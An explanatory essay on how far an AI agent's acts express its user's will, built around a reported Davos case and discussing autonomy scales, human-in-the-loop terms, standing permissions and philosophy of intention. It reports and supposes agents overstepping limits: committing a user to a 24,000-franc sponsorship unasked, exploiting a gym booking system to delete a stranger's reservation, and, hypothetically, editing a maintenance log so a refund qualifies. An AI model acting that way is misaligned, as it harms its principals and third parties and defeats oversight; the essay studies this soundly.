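# Degrees of human will in AI action, from direct control to permission within limits

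## What does it mean for a machine's act to express a person's will?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It can send messages, buy tickets, edit files and accept terms on behalf of the person or organisation that set it to work. Will, in this context, means a settled choice that something be done (some legal and philosophical writers call it volition). How much of an agent's act a person willed varies widely. Sometimes a person picks the exact act and the machine carries it out, and sometimes the person has done little more than switch the machine on. Most of the hard cases lie in between, and one from Davos in early 2026 involves nearly all of the difficulties.

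### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and in the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The New York Times reported the story in March 2026, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on who should answer for the harm that agents do, uses it as a test case.

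That last figure is a little uncertain. In January, before the Times story, Heyneman gave an interview about how police in Davos had held him for 13 hours over a prototype he left unattended at a party. He said he had paid 1,800 euros for a single roundtable, which he then missed (Hoffman, 2026, *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail*). The 1,800 euros may be part of the larger sum.

Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the company that makes the agent, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. The full prompt may have contained some, but on the wording that the press has reported, the problem looks more like a missing instruction. Heyneman asked for a slot, and nothing in the reports suggests that he mentioned a price.

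In 1995, Pattie Maes, a pioneer of software agents at MIT, was already concerned about agents "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf", as MIT Media Lab's *AI agents are here. How much should we let them do?* recalls. *Should you trust new AI agents with your money and data?* (Bisaha and Ruwitch, 2026) describes how technology companies now promote agents as the new way to shop, which makes the concern more pressing.

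### What an agent does with an instruction

When someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, the model produces text and the person decides whether to send it. Yao contrasts this with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent works in a loop, breaking the goal into smaller ones, picking a tool for the next step (such as web search), checking the result and revising its plan. It may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and confirm the booking without further input from the traveller.

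The traveller chose only a destination, a rough date and a rule for ranking the options. The airline, the departure time, the length of the layover and whether the ticket is refundable were left open. Some of these details follow from the rule and the day's prices, so a person who asked for the cheapest flight has little reason to complain that it leaves at dawn. But the instruction does not settle every choice, such as whether to join a travel club that charges a fee after a free month when the lowest fare requires membership.

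Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this gap as unavoidable. People delegate in brief, loose, everyday language, so they hand over discretion along with the task. The agent interprets the request, plans the work, selects the actions, and decides how to report back. The reporting matters because the person often learns what happened only from the agent's own account.

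Longer instructions would help. A line such as "commit me to no payment without asking" would have been enough in Davos, provided the agent followed it. But to write an instruction that settled every step, the person would have to do the planning the agent was supposed to take over, and know in advance things that only turn up along the way, such as the fares and the replies to emails.

Other users have reported problems like Heyneman's. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to classify them. They found 4,367 posts in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they had not expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate instances. In 498 of them the agent had acted outside the task, and in 276 it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. People post about what annoys them, so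 the counts don't measure how often agents fail, but they do show that this kind of complaint recurs. The loss can also fall on someone other than the person who gave the instruction. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an assistant exploited a gym's booking system and removed another customer's reservation to help its owner.

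### The people around the agent

The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. The word comes from the law of agency, where an "agent" is someone with authority to act for somebody else. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense, and calling it one is not evidence of its legal position.

The user gives the instruction, the deployer puts the system to work in an organisation, and the provider builds or supplies it. These roles were fairly easy to assign in Davos, where Heyneman was both user and principal and Tasklet was the provider, but they can be harder to assign elsewhere. Suppose a hotel chain buys an agent from a software company and puts it on its website, and a guest asks the agent for a refund. The guest is the user and the software company is the provider. The hotel chain is both the deployer and the principal, since the agent handles refunds on its behalf. The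 guest's request started the act and the hotel's rules shaped it, so even when the agent works as intended, it is unclear whose will a refund would express.

### Wanting, intending, foreseeing and allowing

The natural thing to say about Heyneman and the sponsorship, "He never wanted that," conflates several things that need to be distinguished.

Wanting is looser than intending. A person can want to speak at Davos and also want to save money without having decided what to do, whereas intending to do something means having settled on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention starts from three forms: intending to do something in the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Heyneman intended to take part in the forum, wrote to the agent with the further intention of getting a slot, and wrote to it intentionally. He did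 not intend the sponsorship in any of these ways.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, on which Yao draws, helps to explain how this can happen. For Bratman, an intention is part of a plan. It rules out some options and guides the smaller intentions that the plan requires. Someone's intention to go to Davos will eventually lead that same person to intend to buy a train ticket. With an AI agent, the person forms the large intention and the system selects the steps, and perhaps no human ever forms the small intentions in between. Yao says that the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how".

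The "what" and the "how" can be hard to separate. In the agent's plan, the 24,000 francs was part of the "how", but for Heyneman, who would have had to find the money, it was surely as much a "what" as the speaking slot. Yao concedes that the way people ordinarily speak of the scope of someone's authority can support either reading here, since a user may authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings or a talk.

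Foreseeing a result is also different from intending it. Someone who takes a taxi to a dawn flight knows that the engine will wake the neighbours, but does not intend to wake them and would be glad if they slept through it. Under the principle of double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* formulates it, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Davos sponsorship does not fit this distinction well. It was a means to the speaking slot, and people normally intend the means they use, but the agent selected this one and, as far as anyone has reported, Heyneman did not foresee it.

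He may well have foreseen that the agent would do something unexpected, even if he didn't foresee a sponsorship contract. He said in Hoffman's interview that he was among the heaviest users of the coding tool Cursor, with 43,000 agent runs in a year. Someone with that much practice presumably knows that agents do unexpected things.

*Contrastive Intentions* proposes that a person never intends an action on its own, but always intends it rather than some alternative. It sounds wrong to say that the taxi passenger intends to wake the neighbours, and much less wrong to say that she intends to wake them rather than miss her flight. If this is right, a short instruction reveals little about what a person intends, because it settles few of these comparisons. Heyneman's request made it clear that he would rather speak at Davos than not, but not whether he would rather owe 24,000 francs than stay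 at home.

Finally, allowing applies to a kind of act. A parent who gives a child pocket money allows sweets in general, without choosing or even knowing about any particular bag. Institutions do the same when they approve rules instead of single decisions, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats a thermostat's set point as a minimal, partial "mandate", meaning a record of what the device is to do on the principal's behalf, which the principal makes by their own act and can revoke. The householder does not choose that the boiler should fire at ten past three in the morning, but it would be odd to say that it fired against the householder's will.

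What an agent is allowed to do differs from what it is able to do and from what somebody asked it to do, though these are easy to confuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user requested. Heyneman's agent was able to write to strangers and accept their terms. A request for a speaking slot plausibly allowed it to write to them, but its ability to accept terms does not show that Heyneman had allowed it to accept these particular terms.

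Some evidence suggests that ordinary users feel these differences. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Drafting and sending an email to a professor produced the sharpest drop in trust, to an average of 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, at 4.65. Students objected when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result a success, a reaction the researchers call "delegation regret". The students had told the agent to send an email, but they had not seen the one it sent. A study of 20 students working with made-up documents is weak evidence, but their reaction is hard to explain if people care only about getting the outcome they wanted.

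However, an act can still be a person's own even if they don't know the steps behind it. The prototype that got Heyneman arrested ran on code that AI had written in a programming language he did not know, and a technical expert working with the Swiss police had to explain it to him. He still presented the prototype as his own. The sponsorship was different because it took something from him that he had not offered.

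### Whose act it is, and who pays

To attribute an act to someone is to treat it as that person's act. Liability is the legal duty that may follow from an act, whether to pay, perform or undergo punishment. If a dinner guest breaks a glass, the act is hers even if the host declines her offer to pay. If a dog breaks the glass, its owner may well have to pay, though nobody thinks the owner broke it.

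In commerce with AI agents, too, who pays for an act is a separate question from whose act it was. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error, CBS News reported. That protection does not settle whether the mistaken purchase was the cardholder's act. Yao similarly distinguishes insurance, which settles who pays, from an account of who is responsible and why. In the Davos case, Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros when the organisers threatened to exclude him, but his payment does not show that the sponsorship was his act. Whether the sponsorship bound him is a question of contract law.

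*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, while Mittal and colleagues mean only the transfer of authority to carry out a task. For AI agents, the narrower definition seems safer. A person can give an agent the authority to send emails, but it is hard to see what it would mean to give it the duty to pay the sponsor's invoice.

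### Neither an accident nor a choice

The sponsorship was a step toward the goal of Heyneman's instruction, unlike an accident such as a mistyped digit or a server fault that sends the same message twice. Heyneman had asked for access to Davos, the businessman had access to sell, and accepting his terms was a way of getting it. Yet nobody chose to accept them. The businessman chose only to sell, Heyneman was asleep, and nothing suggests that anyone at Tasklet, which had built a system capable of negotiating, knew of this negotiation.

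The agent chose the sponsorship in a thin sense, since a system must select actions to be an agent at all. Yao denies that current systems hold commitments or form shared intentions, and others may disagree. But even if the agent had a will of its own and the sponsorship expressed it, that would not settle whether the sponsorship also expressed Heyneman's will.

A carpenter chooses which nail the hammer hits, but an AI agent can make such choices itself, so calling it a tool is not enough to make everything it does the user's act. An act can still be the user's even if he did not choose it. Suppose the businessman had offered a free speaking slot and the agent had accepted it at three in the morning. Heyneman would not have chosen that any more than he chose the sponsorship, but he would presumably have given the talk. He could hardly claim every good bargain as his own and disown every bad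 one because he was asleep. Since he chose neither the free slot nor the sponsorship, something else has to separate them, and the likeliest candidate is what he had allowed beforehand. There are several degrees between an act that a person picks and an act that nobody permitted.

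## What are the degrees between full control and permitted autonomy?

### Scales of automation

Engineers were ranking such degrees long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels of automation have been widely influential. At the lowest level, the operator makes every decision. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and performs it if the operator approves. One level higher, it performs the action unless the operator stops it in time. Higher still, it acts first and reports afterwards, or reports only when the operator asks. At the top, it decides whether to act and whether to tell the operator.

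An undersea arm under development at the same MIT laboratory combined manual and automatic control in a way that a simple division between the two could not describe. To have the arm unscrew a nut, the operator guided it to the nut once, recorded the position and set a force limit. At the press of a button, the arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance, and repeated this until the nut came free, so nobody chose the number of turns. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

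Critics later objected to ranking autonomy on a single scale, because a system may do some tasks alone and leave others to a person. These tasks are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The scale for cars is probably better known. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014, has six levels. The driver does everything at Level 0, has help from one automated system at Level 1, and at Level 2 has help from several working together but must stay engaged. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving. A Level 3 driver must be ready to take over, a Level 4 car needs no intervention under specific conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The scale tracks how much attention the driver must give the road. Even at Level 5, where the driver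 can sleep, a person has presumably still chosen the destination.

### What each level requires of the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. They take one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and describe what the user would have to do at each level.

An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for a summary or a search term. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take back any task. A *consultant* answers the agent's questions, comments on drafts and requests changes, but the agent leads and the user may no longer be able to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only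 read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

At the fourth level, the user is an approver and the agent works almost alone, though the word "approver" suggests close control. In the example, the user confirms the format of the final report but never sees that the agent has already picked the datasets and decided which inaccessible articles to ignore. A level therefore describes an arrangement between a user and an agent, within which some of the agent's acts can be much closer to the user's will than others.

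Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale to agents of every kind. With no autonomy, the system does only what its principal dictates. At the next level, it performs one automated task and the principal directly oversees the rest. At the third level, the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At the fourth, the system needs the principal's input only for critical decisions, and at the fifth, it needs oversight only outside the circumstances it can handle. A fully autonomous system needs no input or oversight from anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

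The two scales look alike, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe what a system can do without help, while Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses cruder terms. A 1965 NASA review of artificial intelligence divided control systems into those with a human "in the loop" and those without, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch applied an expanded version to weapons. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of someone who can override it, and with a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Some writers add a "human in command", who determines how the system works at a high level. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces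 the history of all four terms and proposes a new scale of human involvement.

The US Army lawyer DiNapoli argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on how one draws the loop. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on and off, but on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a piloted one. The pilot is supposed to "call plays" and leave the rest to the uncrewed aircraft. One could reasonably describe the pilot as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

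That disagreement matters beyond weapons because an AI agent often gets only an initial order. A hotel manager who writes a refund rule and goes home is in the loop for refund policy but not for individual refunds. DiNapoli also objects that the idea of a loop sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so a distracted person counts as much as an attentive one. He proposes that the Defense Department ask how far people keep meaningful control over the whole process.

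### What a system can do, may do and can reach

Work published in 2026 separates several things that the older scales combined. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, starts from the fact that an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. It gives every agent two ratings, one for what the agent is capable of and one for what the company allows.

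The allowed levels have informal names. At "hands on", people do the work and call the agent for single tasks. At "instructions on", the agent advises and people act. At "eyes on", the agent acts under supervision. At "mind on", people set goals and constraints beforehand but do not approve the steps. At "mind off", people set policies and the agent runs the operation. The last name is a little misleading, because people have to think hard about the policies before the agent starts.

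Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company allows less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this by itself, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a supervisor watches it and approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers with roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks as well as advise, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

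*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, or how much it does without people, from its agency, or what it can perceive and affect. At the lowest level of agency, a model only reasons about the text it is given. Above it are agents with safe local tools, agents that can read outside sources, agents that can make changes which are easy to reverse, and finally agents that can make payments or alter official records. A program that scans new legislation day and night and posts briefings has a lot of autonomy but little agency, while one that can update any record in a database, but only when an official triggers each step, has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

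Safin and Balta add that whether an act can be undone depends on the act, not on who authorised it. Approving a payment carefully does not make it easier to recover. The scope of an instruction also depends on what the agent's tools can do. When a hotel manager tells an agent to "deal with the complaints", the request is much larger if the agent can spend the hotel's money than if it can only draft replies.

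People who use agents seem to make similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved, how much it should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions.

### Involvement and will

Most of these scales measure how involved a person is. Involvement often goes together with will, but either can be high while the other is low. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times without reading is constantly involved but chooses very little. Someone else may spend a week working out exactly what an agent is allowed to do, then leave it alone for a month.

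A definition of will helps explain the difference. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) start from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's description of the will as "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action", or to leaving it undone. People lean one way and then another as they deliberate, and their will is the inclination they finally act on. Konya and colleagues adapt this, defining will as a person's final, deliberate judgments of preference about the future, which determine that person's voluntary actions. They do not offer the definition as authoritative.

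On this view, will is narrower than preference. Someone who swipes mindlessly through a social media feed shows a preference for some posts over others, but hasn't deliberated. Konya and colleagues conclude that people express will only through deliberate, voluntary acts whose effects they understand. A vote in an election can meet that standard. A click on "approve" can too, but it looks the same when it doesn't. A person who races through fifty proposals has probably decided to clear the queue rather than decided on each proposal. Feng and colleagues list such "rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that work almost alone, since disengaged users take less care over what they approve.

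Konya and colleagues also explain why a person's will should extend beyond their bodily movements. A launch button lets the small force of a finger launch a rocket, and it would be strange to say that someone who knowingly pressed it willed only the pressing. An instruction to an AI agent similarly amplifies a small action, but it can lead to many different acts, whereas the button launches the same rocket every time. The agent's user has to understand this range of possible acts, some of which nobody may have thought of.

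### Six degrees of will

The following table ranks acts by how far a person willed them. No published scale uses quite this ordering, which draws on several of the sources above. The ranking applies to single acts, so one agent can perform acts of every degree in an afternoon.

| Degree | What the person chose | What they knew | Whether they could stop it | Which consequences they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
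| Command | This particular act | The act and its main details | Yes, by not ordering it | Those that plainly follow from the act |
| Approval | To accept a particular act that the system proposed | What the proposal showed, if they read it | Yes, by refusing | Those that the proposal made clear |
| Supervised delegation | A goal | The work as it went on, so far as they could follow it | Yes, if they noticed in time | Those of pursuing the goal by ordinary steps |
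| Standing permission | A class of acts, within limits | The limits, but not the single act | Only by changing or withdrawing the permission beforehand | Those typical of acts within the limits, probably including some mistakes |
| Toleration | To let the system continue | That it does things of this kind which nobody allowed | Yes, by stepping in once they knew | Arguably, more of what they had already seen |
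| Act outside permission | Only that the system should run | Nothing about this act or its kind | Only by switching off the whole system, with no particular reason to | None in particular, beyond some general risk |

Suppose a hotel manager is responsible for refunds, and a guest complains that the heating failed on a night that cost €180. If the manager decides on €90 and tells the agent to pay it, that is a command. If the agent reads the complaint and proposes €90, and the manager accepts before the agent pays it, that is approval. The guest receives the same amount either way, but with approval, the agent suggested the amount and perhaps the refund itself.

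Under supervised delegation, she might ask the agent to settle forty complaints while she watches the refunds appear on a screen with a pause button. She has chosen to have the complaints settled, and she learns the amount of each refund as it goes out.

Next the manager writes a rule that lets the agent refund up to €100 whenever the maintenance log confirms a fault, and she goes on holiday. If the agent makes a refund at three in the morning, it now acts under standing permission. She didn't choose that refund and doesn't know about it, but she did choose that refunds like it should happen. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which describes how access-control software can represent such permissions, distinguishes full delegation, where the agent acts without constraint, from delegation with a limited scope or conditions. The manager's rule has both a limited scope and a condition. The log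 will sometimes be ambiguous, and *Toward a Science of Intent* would have the agent ask whenever it reaches the limit of what it may do. If the manager says yes, she has approved that particular refund.

When she returns, the accounts show that the agent has also been refunding guests who complained about noise. Her rule did not allow this, but the sums are small and the guests are pleased, so she leaves it alone. Noise refunds made after this point fall under toleration. The earlier ones were outside her permission, even though the agent did the same thing in both periods, because she did not yet know about them and had not decided to do nothing. Hobbes's definition includes omissions, so if she considered stopping the noise refunds and decided against it, her inaction expresses a will of some kind, at least that the system should carry on. If she noticed the entries and never gave them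 another thought, it is hard to find any deliberate judgment in what she did.

Finally, the agent receives a complaint that the log does not support, and it edits the log so that the refund will qualify. The manager willed only that the system run. Many of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues gathered from Reddit presumably belong in this category, but some do not. An agent that pays €99 to each of sixty guests because the log records a broken radiator in the lobby has surprised everyone, but it has arguably stayed within the wording of its permission.

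### Where the ordering breaks down

Will varies along at least four dimensions: how specific the person's choice was, how much they knew, how much power they had to stop the act, and how far they accepted its consequences. One act is clearly more willed than another if it scores at least as high on all four and higher on at least one. Many pairs of acts can't be ranked this way, so the degrees don't form a single scale, even though the table looks like one.

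Two managers, Anna and Ben, each use an agent to issue refunds. Anna's agent proposes fifty refunds, and she approves them all within a minute without reading them. Ben writes a rule for his agent, tests it on last year's complaints, caps the total at €3,000 a month, sets that amount aside in his budget, and boards a twelve-hour flight. Anna's choices are more specific, at least in form, because each click approves one refund, and she has more power to stop any of them. Ben knows more about what his agent is likely to do, and he has accepted the cost of its mistakes. Approval ranks above standing permission in the table, but if each agent makes a bad €80 refund, Ben's seems at least as much his own as Anna's seems hers.

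Ranking the two cases requires deciding how much each dimension counts, which may depend on the purpose of the ranking. For example, someone deciding whether to blame Anna will care that she did not read, while a guest who wants to keep the money will care that she clicked. Proposals to tie liability to an agent's level of autonomy have the same problem.

Approval may not deserve its high place among the degrees of control. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the human as an outside source that a program consults, and distinguish cases by whether the human's answer can do more than halt the program. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver can only halt it, which they call "trivial monitoring". If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver performs an "endpoint action". If driver and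 planner go back and forth over the destination, timing and stops, they have an "involved interaction". By this measure, a manager who only accepts or refuses a €90 refund contributes less than one who first discusses the case with the agent.

That seems right about who shaped the refund, but not about who decided it should happen. A diner in a restaurant with only one dish has no say over the menu, but still chooses to eat there rather than leave. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to halt a process is an important safeguard. They also point out how much the form of a question matters. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one route from about a million, and a driver can answer twenty questions but could never read a list that long. An agent that presents too much for approval may therefore give its user less of a choice than one that asks a few good questions.

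Supervised delegation is fragile in a different way, because the power to stop the agent may exist in name only. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* observes that a system's speed will often make appropriate human intervention impossible, and that network delays worsen the problem. If forty refunds go out in two seconds, the manager's pause button is useless. Because she set no limits, she is then worse off than if she had written a rule and left the agent unsupervised. Speed is only one obstacle. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work according to which effective oversight requires an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A manager might have a working button and plenty of time, and still not press it because everybody else seems happy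 with the agent.

The weakest part of this ordering is that it places toleration below standing permission. The manager who knows about the noise refunds has seen actual examples and could stop them with one instruction, while the manager who wrote a rule two years ago and forgot it may not know what it now allows. Toleration therefore ranks higher on knowledge and power. The argument for ranking it lower is that permitting a kind of act means choosing that it should happen, whereas tolerating it only means choosing not to prevent it. This ordering is reasonable, but it gives priority to what a person positively chose, and it becomes less convincing the longer the toleration lasts.

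### Matching a will and carrying one out

Konya and colleagues also offer an account of how a machine's action could serve human will. Their main interest is the will of humanity as a whole, though they allow for systems that serve part of it. Such a system must sense what people will, identify the actions open to it, predict the results, assess how well those results match the will it has sensed, and execute the best action. For one moment in the future, the score of an action *a* is

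Σ P(*x* | *a*) × φ(*x*, *w*)

where *x* is a possible state of the world, P(*x* | *a*) is the probability of that state if the system does *a*, and φ(*x*, *w*) is how well the state matches the will *w*. The system adds up the scores for all later moments and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that a refund has a 90% chance of a result that matches the manager's will perfectly, scoring 1, and a 10% chance of encouraging false claims, scoring 0.2. Its score is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92. If a refusal would certainly produce a result scoring 0.6, the system pays.

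In practice, *w* is mostly guesswork. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth contributes one statement about the future, then spends a year without sleep judging everyone's statements at ten seconds each. They would get through 0.04% of the judgments, and the rest would have to be extrapolated. People's will also rests partly on false beliefs, as when someone opposes a tax law that would lower their taxes. A system that corrected for such errors might serve people better while moving further from anything they had decided.

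A more basic gap is that the formula counts permission only so far as people happen to care about it. The noise refunds might have scored well from the first night, before the manager knew of them, because she would have been content with the results. A neighbour who correctly guesses that someone wants their hedge cut, and cuts it while they are out, has done what they wanted, but the idea and the act were still the neighbour's.

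*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* takes the other approach and traces what an agent does on someone's behalf to the mandate the principal gave it. The agent must translate that mandate into intentions it can pursue, and it may misunderstand what the principal meant. A mandate can therefore lead to something the principal didn't want, which a lucky guess does not. But the mandate connects the refund at three in the morning to something the manager did, whereas only the neighbour's correct guess connects the hedge to its owner.

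## How can permission given in advance make a later act one's own?

The hotel manager on holiday does not choose the €90 refund that her agent pays at three in the morning. If the refund is hers all the same, something she did before she left must have made it so. The argument that it did goes roughly like this:

1. A person can will a class of acts without choosing each act in it.
2. This act belongs to a class that the person willed.
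3. The person knew that the system would choose among the acts in that class.
4. So the act is the person's own.

"The person's own" means here that the person cannot disown the act just by pointing out that something else picked it. It doesn't mean that they must pay for it or deserve blame. Whether a will of this kind can make a contract is a matter for the law.

Someone could accept all three premises and still hold that the refund was the software company's act, or nobody's. The argument therefore also needs the principle that whoever wills a class of acts, and knowingly leaves the choice within it to something else, owns the act that results. Most of the serious objections are to this principle. The premises are easier to defend, though each holds only within limits.

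### Testing the premises

People will classes of acts all the time, as premise 1 requires. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, imagines a person who wants one of two cookies on a tray and does not care which. That person intends to take cookie A or cookie B, and has no more specific intention. Something must still settle which cookie the person takes, but any psychological or physiological mechanism can settle it.

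If a quirk of the nervous system can complete an intention, perhaps an AI agent can too. This goes beyond Ferrero's claim, which is about mechanisms inside the person, but the conditions for such an intention to be adequate apply well to AI agents. The person must be indifferent between the options, and the options must not need different preparations or have different long-term effects. A choice between refunds of €88 and €90 meets these conditions, but a choice between a free speaking slot at Davos and one that costs 24,000 francs does not.

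Ferrero is mainly interested in a different kind of "or". A traveller who intends to go to a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria may not be indifferent between them. She can't yet tell which is better, so she plans to keep both possible and choose when she knows more. Her intention includes that later choice. If she tells an AI agent that she is going to "Italy or Austria" and it books Austria, it has treated her as indifferent and made the choice she was keeping for later. A person can reasonably settle for either of two options without being indifferent, if they are momentous and she expects never to be able to rank them. But the class that someone has willed may well be smaller than the class their words describe.

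Premise 2 is harder to test than it looks, because every act belongs to many classes. When Heyneman's agent accepted the sponsorship in Davos, it sent an email, secured a place at the forum, and committed him to a debt. The quarrel was about the debt, so permission for the first two would not settle it. The permission has to cover the act under the disputed description, because otherwise almost any permission would cover almost any act.

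Premise 3 concerns what the person knew. A manager who believes that her software looks up every refund in a fixed table does not know that it chooses anything. Suppose she is right, but over the weekend the provider replaces the table with a language model that weighs each complaint. Her rule is the same, but she never agreed to leave those decisions to a model. Even someone who knows that a system will choose may know little about what it will choose. Someone who hands a stranger €50 and asks for "something nice" knows that the stranger will choose, but has very little idea what the stranger will buy. Such knowledge comes in degrees, so ownership probably does too.

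### Plans with gaps in them

Bratman's planning theory offers the best support for the linking principle. It starts from the fact that thinking takes time, during which the world changes. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed a reasoning system around this limit, intending it for robots as well as people. An agent that weighed all its options again at every moment would get little done, so agents have to commit to plans. These plans have to be partial, because nobody can foresee enough to make detailed plans for the far future worthwhile. In one of their examples, a woman decides to pick up a book at the bookshop but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use.

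Her plan guides her even with these gaps. It gives her the definite problem of how to get to the shop, rules out options that would stop her getting there, and lets her arrange the rest of the day on the assumption that she will have the book. She must fill in the gaps in time for the plan to work, a requirement that Bratman and colleagues call means-end coherence. When she pays with her MasterCard, she is carrying out her earlier decision to buy the book, and it would be odd to call the purchase only partly hers because she had not yet picked the card when she made that decision.

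People don't decide every detail of what they do. In *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), a skilled basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot, which requires stopping on the left foot. The player need not intend the stop, because people plan at a level of abstraction that suits their skills. But a player who has recently injured that foot, and notices the stop while making it, stops on it intentionally. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

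In these examples, however, the person who made the plan also works out its details. The basketball player supplies the skill, whereas the manager relies on the agent's. This difference may affect how we describe what the manager did. A homeowner who hires a builder can truthfully say "I built an extension", but not "I intentionally laid the bricks".

A more serious difference is in the filter. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is consistent with a plan to buy a book, but not with a plan to pay cash for it. The woman can easily avoid the clash because she knows about both plans. She also has what they call a filter override, which makes her reconsider a plan when an important problem or opportunity turns up. If the shop wanted €24,000 for the book, she would reconsider buying it rather than just use a different card.

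An AI agent given a one-line instruction has that plan but not the person's other plans, and it may have no mechanism for stopping where the person would reconsider. Bratman's theory therefore supports a more modest linking principle. A detail that something else fills in is the planner's own to the extent that it fits the planner's other plans and that the system would have stopped where the planner would have reconsidered. The €90 refund easily passes this test, but the Davos sponsorship fails because Heyneman's other plans presumably did not leave 24,000 francs to spare. Yao applies Bratman's theory to tort law.

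An awkward consequence of the modest principle is that ownership depends partly on plans an outsider cannot see. The Swiss businessman, for example, could not inspect Heyneman's budget. That may be a good reason for the law to use a different test, but it doesn't show that the principle is wrong about will.

### Doing and allowing

Permission sounds like a weak connection to an act, because "allow" also means "fail to prevent". Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's account, in which a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise stop. Someone who removes a barrier to the sequence, or fails to stop it, only allows the harm.

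Suppose the agent takes a payment from the wrong guest's card. A receptionist who notices and says nothing has failed to stop the sequence, but the manager wrote the rule and switched the agent on. On Foot's account, she looks more like someone who did the harm than someone who allowed it, even though people would say she "allowed" the agent to handle payments. Permitting an AI agent to act means both authorising it and starting it, and the usual examples of allowing don't involve starting anything.

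On Jonathan Bennett's rival account, the answer depends on which day we consider. For Bennett, roughly, a person makes something happen if most of the ways they could have behaved at the time would not have led to it. On the night of the mistaken payment, the manager was on holiday, and the payment would have gone through whatever she did, with few exceptions, so she merely allowed it. On the day she set up the agent, almost anything else she might have done would have prevented the payment, so she made it happen. The argument from permission relies on the day of the set-up, which seems right, since that was when she last made a decision about payments. But this means the argument cannot rest on her relation to the act when it occurs.

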